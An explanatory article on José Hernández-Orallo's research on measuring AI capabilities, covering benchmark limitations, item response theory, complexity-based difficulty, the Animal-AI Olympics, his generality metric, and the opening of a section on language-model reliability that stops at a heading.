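# José Hernández-Orallo's work on measuring AI capabilities, 2016 to 2024

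## What did "The Measure of All Minds" say was wrong with testing AI?

AI evaluation is the branch of AI research that tries to establish what AI systems can do and how far people can rely on them. Its usual tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or problems. Researchers run a system on each one and publish the percentage it gets right. José Hernández-Orallo, a Spanish computer scientist, has based his work since the late 1990s on the view that people can learn much less from these percentages than it seems. His longest work on the question is the 568-page book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017).

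Hernández-Orallo is a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València and Director of Research at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In 2023 he signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems, and the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to his website, he sits on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models. Safety was already part of his case for measurement when *The Measure of All Minds* came out. Hernandez-Orallo (2017), in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, argued that nobody can make much progress on the dangers of superintelligence without an effective way to measure intelligence. He thought autonomous machines with too little intelligence were the nearer danger.

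### A score depends on the items

Hernández-Orallo used addition as an example in his interview with Barbara Steffen, *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo*. Nobody can do all additions, since some have more digits than anyone could ever finish. Suppose a program always adds numbers of up to five digits correctly and always gets longer ones wrong. The same program would score 80% on a test where 80 of the 100 sums are short, and 20% on a test where only 20 are.

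Each percentage measures performance, which depends on both the program and the set of items. "It can add numbers of up to five digits" describes a capability, which is a property of the program itself. Anyone who knows the program's capability can predict whether it will get a sum right, even if that sum appeared on neither test. Describing a capability this way requires a scale of difficulty, which here is the number of digits. Hernández-Orallo pointed out that this scale is only rough, since 11111 + 22222 is long but easy.

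Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, a survey that he reworked into a 2017 article for *Artificial Intelligence Review*, wrote the usual practice as a formula:

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p)=\sum_{\mu\in M}p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system, $M$ is the set of items, $p(\mu)$ is the weight of item $\mu$, and $\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$ is the system's expected result on that item. The overall result depends heavily on the choice of $M$ and $p$.

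That does no harm when $M$ is the job itself. The buyer of a machine that sorts post wants to know how well it sorts post. Hernández-Orallo calls this task-oriented evaluation and thinks it right for specialised systems. The trouble starts with assistants, household robots and other machines whose users will give them jobs that no tester foresaw. For these he wants ability-oriented evaluation, which estimates the reasoning, inductive learning or spatial skill that a system brings to any job. ("Ability" here means the same as capability.)

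He traced the split to two old definitions of the field. Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. By that standard progress had been impressive, with advances in chess in the 1990s, speech recognition in the 2000s, and poker and driving in the 2010s. John McCarthy defined AI as the making of intelligent machines. Hernández-Orallo complained that nobody could say whether there had been progress by that standard, because no test in use could show whether the machines of 2014 were more intelligent than those of fifty years before.

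The survey also lists ways that task scores mislead. If the items are public and few, a programmer can build what he calls a "big switch", which recognises the problem and runs a ready-made solution. Even developers who don't cheat build what they have learnt from the items into the system, so a benchmark partly evaluates the developers. On this view, it was the team behind Deep Blue that beat Kasparov. Machine-learning researchers often compared a few algorithms on a few datasets from a public repository, and could choose both to suit themselves. In contests between systems, a win depends on which other systems entered. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had already noted that results are not comparable even between two consecutive editions of the same competition.

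In *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo concluded that evaluating a system on particular tasks can't explain or predict its performance on any others. This is too strong if taken literally, since a system that does well on one set of items will often do well on a similar set. But the score doesn't show how similar the sets must be. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, still uses the distinction to argue that isolated successes are poor evidence of how a system will behave when conditions change.

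### What item response theory can and cannot do

Psychologists met the same problem with people long ago, and their solution is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. It starts from a table of answers, which the Stanford AIMS Lab calls the response matrix. Here is an invented one:

| System | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
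|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

Three of the four systems solve item 1, so it looks easy. Only one solves item 3 and only one solves item 4, so those look hard. The theory turns this intuition into a curve for each item. In a very common version, the probability that a test-taker of ability $\theta$ answers correctly is

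$$p(\theta)=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $b$ is the item's difficulty, $a$ governs how sharply the item separates weak test-takers from strong ones, and $c$ is the chance of a lucky guess. Take an item with $a=1.5$, $b=3$ and $c=0.1$. A test-taker of ability 0 gets it right 11% of the time, one of ability 3 gets it right 55% of the time, and one of ability 5 about 96% of the time. Software looks for the difficulties and abilities that best fit the whole table. With those in hand, a tester can also stop giving everyone the same items and send harder ones to whoever is succeeding.

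Software costs almost nothing to copy, so someone could add four copies of system D to the table, bringing it to eight rows. Five of the eight test-takers would then solve item 4, while three would solve item 1, two would solve item 2 and one would solve item 3. Item 4, which was tied for hardest, would become the easiest, and a new test-taker would earn less credit for solving it than before, even though no item or system had changed.

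This is acceptable in psychology because the adult population of a country changes slowly and anyone can draw a sample from it, but AI systems have no such population. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a 2024 tutorial in which Hernández-Orallo took part, describes the population of AI systems in its slides as "too volatile/arbitrary" and concludes that one system's ability depends on the abilities of the others. It adds that a new item has no difficulty value until other systems have tried it, so the method cannot predict how any system will do on it. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants evaluation to predict performance.

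Using existing human tests doesn't solve the problem. Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed giving IQ tests to Watson, the IBM program that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), David Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied by pointing to a program that Pritika Sanghi and Dowe had written in 2003. It had fewer than 1,000 lines of code and averaged about 96 across twelve IQ tests, with scores ranging from 59 to 112.5. Most of the questions Sanghi and Dowe had seen came in a few formats, such as filling in a missing letter or number, so they wrote a routine for each. They were clear that the program was not intelligent. An IQ score is informative about a person because people who do well on such puzzles also tend to do well at many other things. Psychologists established that link by testing humans, and it might not hold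 for machines.

### Difficulty without a population

Hernández-Orallo wanted to relate ability to difficulty, as psychometricians do, but without a reference population. *Universal psychometrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda, 2014) presented the larger project of the same name as the measurement of cognitive abilities in the "machine kingdom". This term deliberately widens the animal kingdom to cover humans, other animals, computers, and hybrids and groups of these. The tester may change the interface to suit the subject, as long as the difficulty of the items stays the same.

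An example in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) shows why a task's difficulty has to be defined independently of the subjects who attempt it. Talon, a bottlenose dolphin in Florida, earned a reward for choosing whichever of two boards had fewer dots. Researchers have given similar tasks to salamanders, pigeons and elephants, and a fairly simple computer program solves Talon's perfectly. If difficulty were measured by counting failures, it would depend entirely on which subjects were tested.

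His alternative comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object by the programs that can produce it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. No procedure can compute $K$ in general. Leonid Levin's variant, $Kt$, adds a charge for running time, which makes it computable:

$$Kt(x)=\min_{q\,:\,U(q)=x}\left[L(q)+\log_2 S(q)\right]$$

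The minimum runs over all programs $q$ that output $x$ on some reference machine $U$. $L(q)$ is the program's length in bits and $S(q)$ is the number of steps it takes. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + 10 = 30. A 24-bit program that produces the same output in 16 steps has a total of 24 + 4 = 28, which is lower even though the program is longer.

Adding these two quantities makes sense because someone who does not know the solution could try programs, shortest first. There are about $2^L$ programs of length $L$, so running each for $S$ steps takes about $2^L\times S$ steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is $L+\log_2 S$. On this reading, difficulty is the logarithm of the work it takes to find a solution and check it, so one extra unit of difficulty means twice the work.

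In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo had built a test on this idea, the C-test, which asks for the next letter in a series. One published item runs

a, d, g, j, …

and has difficulty 9 (by a variant of $Kt$). A program could store the letters one by one, but then it grows with every letter. A cheaper one stores a starting letter and a jump: begin at *a*, print the letter, move three places along the alphabet, repeat. If it keeps running it prints *m*, which is the answer. Compare an item of difficulty 12:

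a, a, z, c, y, e, x, …

The letters in odd positions go backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and those in even positions go forwards two at a time (a, c, e), so the next letter is *g*. A program for this series is longer because it has to keep track of two places in the alphabet, two jumps and the alternation between them. Three extra units of difficulty correspond to roughly eight times as much search. Neither difficulty value required anyone to take the test. The generator also applied conditions meant to leave each series with one unquestionable continuation.

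The scoring follows the same logic. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, gives it as

$$I(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}h^{e}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Hit}(\pi,x_{i,h})$$

with $N$ series at each difficulty $h$, and $\mathrm{Hit}$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Setting $e=0$ gives every difficulty the same weight. A plot of the success rate at each difficulty is what he calls an agent characteristic curve. Two systems can have the same total and quite different curves, which is the seed of his later measure of generality.

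In preliminary trials, people did worse on the C-test as the calculated difficulty rose, and their results correlated with their IQ scores. This is striking because the difficulty was calculated from a theory of computation, without any human data. But it doesn't make the C-test a test of general intelligence. The items resemble those in IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo accepted that Sanghi and Dowe's small program had ruled it out as one, at least for machines.

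### Averaging over every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same mathematics for a much more sweeping definition. In Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), an agent's intelligence is its expected reward across all computable environments, where an environment is any process that receives actions and sends back observations and rewards:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

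This is the formula for average performance, with $M$ enlarged to include all computable environments and the weights fixed by complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit environment has about a thousandth of the weight of a 10-bit one.

Hernández-Orallo objects that Legg and Hutter's definition relies on $K$, which is not computable, that it ignores time, and that many environments do not distinguish good agents from bad ones. His main complaint concerns what makes a task hard. A player might be able to win an intricate video game by holding down one button, in which case the environment is complex but the task is trivial. This cannot happen in the C-test, because the solver has to find the same program that generates the series. It can happen in interactive tasks, so he argues that their difficulty should depend on the complexity of the simplest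 acceptable solution, not that of the environment. He presented the idea at a conference on artificial general intelligence in *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015). His approach also lets the tester decide how much each level of difficulty should count, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights always favour the easier levels.

The two groups still held similar views. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a workable approximation of the Legg-Hutter measure and strongly supported general-purpose tests of the kind Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had proposed.

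### When Q-learning scored as well as people

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), including Hernández-Orallo, tried a simplified version of such a test on both humans and AI to see whether it would work in practice. The player moves between the cells of a small network. Two other characters, Good and Evil, move around it in repeating patterns and leave rewards and penalties in the cells they visit. The player does not know which is which and has to work out whom to follow. A player who moves at random scores zero on average.

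Twenty PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department took the test. They played seven environments of three to nine cells, 350 moves in total, on a screen with coloured squares and deliberately neutral symbols. Q-learning played the same environments. It is a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference well within chance (P = 0.506). Rewards fell for both as the calculated complexity of the patterns rose, with a correlation of −0.444 for Q-learning and −0.257 for the people. The complexity measure therefore worked as a scale of difficulty, but the test results did not separate a simple algorithm from university staff.

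The way the experiment was run could partly excuse the test. The experimenters had tuned Q-learning on 400 combinations of settings, which helped it. They reset the program between exercises but could not do the same with the people. The sample was also small. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues considered these points but still thought the test was not general enough, since none of them considered Q-learning very intelligent. They blamed the choice of environments. Drawing environments from a universal distribution makes very simple patterns very likely and leaves almost no room for social life, rich interaction or building on earlier learning. They also concluded that, in cross-species testing generally, a test that is valid for humans, or for machines, may be useless for placing both on a single scale.

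This paper ends, after this result, by suggesting "universal psychometrics" as the name of a new discipline. The book partly answers the problem with what Hernández-Orallo calls the Darwin–Wallace distribution. Dowe describes it as considering the aptitude of things in environments where they have evolved to survive.

### Objections

Any measure based on program length depends on the machine that runs the programs. A machine with a built-in instruction for alternating between two series would shorten the solution to the 12-point item above, and perhaps make it easier than the 9-point one. The standard defence is that any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed add-on program, so values of $K$ on two machines differ by at most a constant (the invariance theorem), but that constant may be large. Hernández-Orallo answers that this is a much bigger problem for Legg and Hutter's measure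 than for his. Their weights concentrate on the smallest values of $K$, where a constant matters most, and by choosing the machine one can get virtually any measure of performance. For the C-test, he constrained the generator to reduce the dependence. His criticism of Legg and Hutter is fair, but the C-test's difficulties of 9 and 12 are also small, so a constant could matter there too.

The more important limit is probably practical, because nobody knows how to find the program that uses the fewest resources to answer a question about contract law, or how long that program is. For ordinary items, Hernández-Orallo's group has since turned to demand levels, which rate how much of each capability an item requires, in Zhou and colleagues' *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*.

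In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected universal psychometrics along with Legg and Hutter's measure. He argued that intelligence always has a scope, and that the only scope anyone can meaningfully test for now is the range of tasks that matter to humans, so a human frame of reference is necessary. He also objected to inferring intelligence from skill, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. A test therefore has to control for both and measure how efficiently the system learns. Developers can raise scores on psychometric tests in the same way once they know the kinds of question in advance.

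Hernández-Orallo and Chollet mostly agree about "bought" skill, since the "big switch" and the IQ program are examples of it. They disagree about whether tests should be based on humans. The Q-learning experiment gives Chollet some support here, because a test built without reference to human life could not tell people from a simple algorithm. But Hernández-Orallo's 2014 survey had already given a warning that could serve as a reply. It said that testers who start from human tasks will be tempted to pick whatever machines still find hard and replace it each time machines catch up, as happens with the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. A scale made for humans is also of little use for a system that surpasses them.

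The book got favourable reviews and won a 2018 PROSE Award from the Association of American Publishers. The publisher's page quotes Detterman, whose IQ challenge Hernández-Orallo had opposed, calling it "a vital achievement". It also quotes Dowe, a long-standing co-author, and Stephen Cave in the *Financial Times*, who was then running the Cambridge centre where Hernández-Orallo now works. The blog Bayesian Investor (2017) gave a more independent verdict. Its reviewer spent nearly 200 pages wondering whether the book would get to anything important, then reached the C-test and was impressed by its well-defined concept, its objective rule for right answers, and its having hardly any cultural bias beyond the choice and order of the alphabet. The reviewer was disappointed a little later, when Hernández-Orallo explained that the test was too narrow to measure intelligence. The reviewer was also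 unconvinced by his argument that compression is an inadequate measure of intelligence because some algorithms are better than humans at lossless compression. Humans hardly ever attempt lossless compression, so it is hard to compare them fairly with algorithms.

Overall, the reviewer thought the best parts of Hernández-Orallo's book came close in quality to Judea Pearl's *Causality* and E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, but that it achieved a smaller fraction of its author's ambitions than those books did. Hernández-Orallo might not object, since he told Steffen that the book never defines intelligence, has more open questions than answers, and mostly points out things that do not work.

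## How can animals, people and machines be measured on the same scale?

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had drawn their test environments from mathematics, and the resulting test did not distinguish university staff from Q-learning. An alternative was to borrow from comparative psychologists, who already compare very different minds. They have spent more than a century devising tests for rats, crows and chimpanzees, none of which can follow spoken instructions. Hernández-Orallo began working with some of them through the Kinds of Intelligence programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

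The programme studies machines, humans and other animals together. Its ultimate aim, according to the University of Cambridge Department of History and Philosophy of Science, is to map the space of possible intelligences, whether biological, artificial or hybrid. The founders hoped the map would also improve predictions about artificial general intelligence and its risks. The first director was Marta Halina, a philosopher of science. Her colleagues included the philosophers Henry Shevlin and Karina Vold, the psychologists Lucy Cheke and Alison Gopnik, and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics who also worked at DeepMind. Hernández-Orallo, one of the programme's computer scientists, helped organise its symposium at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and co-wrote most of the work described below. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page *Kinds of intelligence*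 also lists a project on measuring the capabilities and generality of AI, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded from 2021 to 2023.

### Animal tests for software

A good animal experiment makes it hard to succeed without the skill being tested. In one common test of spatial memory, a rat looks for food in a maze with eight arms. A rat that keeps going back down arms it has already emptied is probably not remembering where it has been. The experimenter has to mask the smell of the food, or the rat could find it by smell instead of memory.

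Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory for experiments like this, described in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019). The agent is a sphere in a fenced square 40 times as wide as itself. It sees through one camera and can only move forwards or backwards and turn. Green and gold spheres are food, while red spheres and red or orange patches of floor reduce the score. The experimenter can add walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes, or turn the lights off.

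To show why the choice of training matters, Beyret and colleagues trained one agent on randomised 2 × 2 mazes and another in arenas with more and more randomly placed walls. On new 2 × 2 mazes, the maze-trained agent succeeded 99% of the time and the other agent 64%. On circular mazes, which neither had seen, they succeeded 41% and 39% of the time. Testing only on 2 × 2 mazes would have made the maze-trained agent look far better at mazes in general, although most of its advantage was limited to 2 × 2 mazes.

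The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, therefore kept its tests secret. Entrants could train their agents in the arena however they liked but, like animals, would not know the exact tasks in advance (McGill, Beyret and Halina, 2019, *Challenge Accepted*). Sixty teams took part over four months. The competition had 300 tasks in three variants each, nearly all adapted from animal research.

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The best score in any category was 88%, on Y-shaped mazes that offer a choice between two visible rewards. No entrant passed more than 26% of the tests of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, or more than 10% of the tests of tool use. The organisers had written a simple program that steered towards the colours of food and away from those of punishments. It passed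 41% of the tasks with falling or raised food, while the entrants with higher overall scores averaged 31% on those tasks. Many of these entrants did not recognise food in the top half of their view, presumably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground.

### Children in the same arena

Beyret and colleagues had estimated human performance at close to 100%. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) tested this estimate in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* by turning 40 of the tasks into an online game for children. They compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 competition agents, excluding any child or agent that could not do the most basic tasks. The children averaged 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well at fetching visible food and choosing between visible rewards, but the children did better on all eight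 harder levels.

The agents' mistakes are more informative than their average scores. Trrrrr, the agent that won the Olympics, solved a maze with the food inside a Y-shaped fence but failed when it started inside the fence and the food was at the tip. Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, kept driving into a transparent wall with food behind it. The agents as a group also did much worse at a simple navigation task when the walls and floor were an unusual colour. Someone who saw only the successes could easily have concluded that the agents were able to get round obstacles.

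But the children scored far below 100%. They mostly failed tasks that involved dragging food out of a danger zone with a hook, although human infants can solve similar string-pulling problems with real objects. The game had no way to pull, and the hook was too big to see all at once. The children's results correlated with their experience of joystick games but showed no clear relationship with age. They played at home without an experimenter present and had twice as long as the agents for each task. Voudouris and colleagues also did not know how most of the agents had been trained. The gap between the children and the agents is large enough to remain after allowing for much of this, but it reflects skill at a video game as well as physical common sense.

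Language models did no better when researchers first tested them in the arena. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) reports that the models did worse than children and never beat the ten best competition agents, though far stronger models have appeared since. The environment is still in use. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) describe a new version with a library of over 12,000 tasks on object permanence alone.

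### Working out why an agent failed

Suppose an agent does not fetch food that has rolled behind a wall. It may lack object permanence, it may have forgotten which wall the food went behind, or it may be bad at steering round walls. If it does well on difficult mazes and memory tasks, it probably lacks object permanence. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a statistical method in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023).

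Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues use a model they call a measurement layout, a network that specifies how a task's features and a system's capabilities combine to produce success or failure. The researchers draw the network beforehand. Software then estimates the capability levels that would best explain the system's results, with a margin of uncertainty for each. Unlike item response theory, a measurement layout needs only the results of the system under study, if the tasks vary enough.

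Burden and colleagues tried this on 68 Olympics agents and 69 simple tasks, which differed in the size of the food, its distance and its direction. Leaving out a term for random failures and another for a preference for left or right, their layout is roughly

$$P(\text{success})\approx\sigma(\text{navigation}-\text{distance})\times\sigma(\text{vision}-\text{smallness})$$

where $\sigma$ converts the margin between a capability and a demand into a number from 0 to 1. "Distance" here includes the extra difficulty of food that starts behind the agent. The two parts multiply because good steering cannot make up for bad eyesight. With a navigation factor of 0.9 and a vision factor of 0.2, the chance of success is only 18%.

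One agent, Juohmaru, passed 54% of the tasks. Its estimated navigation ability was 2.50 (standard deviation 1.08) on a scale up to 5.3, and its estimated visual ability was 0.92 (standard deviation 0.44) on a scale up to 1.9. It failed more often as the food got smaller or farther away, as the layout would predict. These estimates are rough, but when Burden and colleagues held back a fifth of the tasks, the layout still predicted the results better than an agent's average score did, at least for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time.

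Nobody knows the true abilities of the Olympics agents, so Burden and colleagues split into two teams for a stricter check. One team simulated 30 agents with chosen strengths and weaknesses on tests of object permanence, and the other tried to infer these from the results alone. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did not catch the "fraudsters", which followed tricks such as going to the place where the food was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only when the food was in a cup, because the layout did not include the type of task. A layout can reveal only explanations that its designers thought of, and they need detailed knowledge of the domain to draw one.

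### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo had already proposed a measure that requires less of the tester, who needs only a scale of difficulty and one system's results. It separates how difficult a task the system can solve from how completely it solves tasks up to that difficulty. People often conflate the two when they talk about general intelligence.

Crosby and colleagues had tried a simpler measure on the Olympics agents. They considered an agent more general if its scores varied less between categories, and only Trrrrr and ironbar met their standard for generality. But the result depends on how the tester sorts tasks into categories. An agent could score evenly across six categories and still fail every problem of some kind that is scattered among them. An agent that solves all the easy problems and none of the hard ones will look uneven if some categories are harder than others.

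Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, start instead from the agent characteristic curve. Let $\psi(h)$ be the agent's success rate on items of difficulty $h$. Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty\psi(h)\,dh$$

This is different from an average score, because adding more easy items to the test does not change the success rate at each difficulty. The next quantity, the first moment, gives successes on harder items more weight:

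$$M=\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Dividing $M$ by $\Psi$ gives the average difficulty at which the agent succeeds. If it solves everything up to difficulty $\Psi$ and nothing beyond, that average is exactly $\Psi/2$, so $2M=\Psi^2$. Spread measures the departure from this ideal, and generality is its reciprocal:

$$S=\sqrt{2M-\Psi^2},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{1}{S}$$

Here are three invented agents on items with difficulties from 0 to 10. They all have a capability of 5.

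| What the agent solves | $\Psi$ | $M$ | $S$ | $1/S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything below 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half the items at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Only items above 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

All three agents would score 50% on a test with the same number of items at each difficulty level, but capability fully predicts the results of only the agent with no spread. The agent that solves only items above 5 is the strangest, though failures on easy items later became a practical concern with language models.

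If an agent solves everything below a limit that varies from one try to the next, its capability is the average limit and its spread is the standard deviation of the limits. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for limits that follow a normal distribution, and the same algebra works for any curve that never rises. The agent that solves half of everything behaves as if its limit were 0 on half its tries and 10 on the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 5.

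Because $1/S$ depends on the units of difficulty, the comparisons below use a rescaled version that runs from −1 to 1. The three agents in the table would get 1, 0 and −1.

Generality in this sense does not require much capability. An assistant that could do every simple task and nothing harder would be very general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that this could help with safety, since developers might build general systems while limiting their capability by restricting their resources.

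### People, monkeys and Atari players

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to a wide range of old and new data. The last column below gives the correlation between generality and capability.

| Test | Subjects | Mean generality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
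| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Atari games, difficulty set against a human player | 23 AI systems | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Atari games, difficulty from rankings | 23 AI systems and a human | 0.83 | −0.17 |

In the mazes, people had to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. About 13% of them had negative generality, meaning they tended to fail on the easier mazes. The letter series came from the C-test, with Levin's $Kt$ as the measure of difficulty. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some hard series that fit this pattern but failed simple ones that didn't.

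In the object recognition test, subjects saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it showed. Humans were both the most capable and the most general. Humans and macaques got more than 60% right at all the lowest difficulties, which none of the networks did. The correlation of 0.92 is based on only eight groups and a narrow range of difficulties, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the design of the experiment may have caused it.

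They also reanalysed the data from Insa-Cabrera and colleagues and found that Q-learning was more general than the people. Measuring generality therefore does not fix that test's problems, and a high value on a narrow set of tasks is weak evidence of intelligence in the ordinary sense.

These correlations bear on an old dispute in psychology. Charles Spearman explained the link between people's scores on different mental tests by a general factor, *g*. His law of diminishing returns holds that *g* shows up more strongly in less able groups. If the law applied to the new measures, generality would fall as capability rose. Most of the correlations are close to zero or positive, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues find no support for the law in this form.

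That doesn't refute Spearman, because *g* describes how scores vary together across a group, while generality describes one individual's results at different difficulties. Some members of a group can be very general even when *g* is weak. In the maze data, some individuals were very general although no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation between people.

### Whose difficulty?

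The measure is only as good as the scale of difficulty, and one of the data sets, the iris data, shows how much the scale can matter. It contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species and is a standard exercise in machine learning. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues took 419 programs that classify the flowers and calculated each flower's difficulty in two ways. One method counts how many of the ten most similar flowers belong to a different species. The other builds a decision tree and counts the questions needed to classify the flower.

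Both scales are sensible, but they give different results. On the scale based on similar flowers, mean generality was 0.75 and its correlation with capability was −0.32, which looks like diminishing returns. On the one based on the decision tree, the figures were 0.84 and 0.11. The most capable classifier also changed, from a neural network on the first scale to a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, on the second.

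Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They attribute the negative correlation to an unusual U-shaped pattern in the data, and recommend basing difficulty on the task itself, for instance on how distorted an image is or how much memory a solution requires. They also recommend that items range from trivial to practically impossible. They hope someone may eventually find a universal measure of difficulty, but offer no rule for choosing between reasonable measures that disagree.

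This makes low generality hard to interpret. It may mean that an agent is erratic, or that the scale does not capture what makes the items hard for it. The authors use both explanations. They suggest that people with negative generality on the mazes used specialised strategies, which would make the people the cause, not the scale. The rats had to tell a new odour from up to 71 old ones, and researchers usually assume that a rat does well until its memory is full. The authors take low generality in the rats as a reason to doubt that assumption.

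The problem is worse when the subjects are very different. In the study by Voudouris and colleagues, children's scores fell steadily over the ten levels, which the designers had ordered by difficulty, but the agents' average scores showed no significant trend. Basing difficulty on other subjects' results, as with the Atari games, makes the measure depend on a population again, which Hernández-Orallo had wanted to avoid. A common scale for animals, people and machines has to base difficulty on the tasks themselves, and researchers must still show that it predicts failure in each kind of subject.

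### Generality as a replacement for intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model* (November 2025), Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard used the 2021 work to argue that evaluators should measure generality rather than intelligence. They point out that language models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that grew out of Chollet's work, do not necessarily do better in human preference ratings or on practical tasks. In their view, the concept of intelligence adds two unnecessary assumptions to evaluation, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence and that a single hidden property explains success. They argue that measuring generality requires only a varied set of tasks and a record of how the system does on them.

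Dhar and colleagues make a sound case against relying on averages, as the example of the three agents that each score 50% shows. But they also define generality as expected performance across tasks, which is an average and would rate all three agents as equally general.

They credit their other definition, based on spread, to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but use a new formula that measures how far the difficulties of the items an agent solves lie from their average. This formula gives a spread of about 3.2 to both the agent that solves everything below 5 and the agent that solves only items above 5. It therefore rates them as equally general, even though the second fails every easy item. The 2021 formula gives them spreads of 0 and 7.07, and would have suited the argument much better.

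## Do larger and more instructable language models become less reliable?

By 2023 low generality had become a practical problem. Millions of people were using language models, and a model that could add 50-digit numbers might still get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested in 2022 that the mismatch between what people and models find hard might diminish over time, according to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found no sign of this in 32 models. Their *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, came from a project that Hernández-Orallo led.

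Developers had been improving their models by scaling them up, with more parameters, data and computing power, and then shaping them up through instruction tuning, human feedback or output filters. Zhou and colleagues asked whether either method made the models' errors easier for users to anticipate. Their results describe models from 2020 to 2023, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

### Thirty-two models and five tasks

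Ten of the models were OpenAI's, from the small GPT-3 ada to GPT-4. Ten were from Meta's LLaMA family, and twelve were from the BLOOM family, developed by the open research collaboration BigScience. Seventeen were raw and fifteen were shaped-up. The LLaMA and BLOOM families included nine pairs of a raw and a shaped-up model with the same original training.

| Task | Items | Scale of difficulty | Example, with expected human failure rate |
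|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35%) |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Number of letters | "ngiotuq", for "quoting" (50%) |
| City locations | 2,341 | How obscure the city is | The largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92%) |
| Science questions | 1,544 | Human ratings | What happens when light shines through a diamond (37%) |
| Text transformations | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change | Picking out the domain of an email address (39%) |

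Zhou and colleagues gave each model every item in 15 wordings, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams and the internet. This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to mark by hand, so they used simple rules to classify each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

The failure rates in the table come from the first of two human studies. Participants attempted items and estimated how likely people were to fail them. Zhou and colleagues chose the difficulty measures that best matched these estimates, then converted them all to a scale from 0 to 100. Hernández-Orallo had spent years looking for measures of difficulty that did not depend on a population. Here he and his co-authors deliberately tied difficulty to a human population because they wanted to know whether models fail where users expect them to.

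In the second study, participants marked each model response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues recruited participants for both studies through Prolific, an online platform, and paid them £9 an hour. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, which helps explain why some of the expected failure rates are so high.

### No safe range of easy questions

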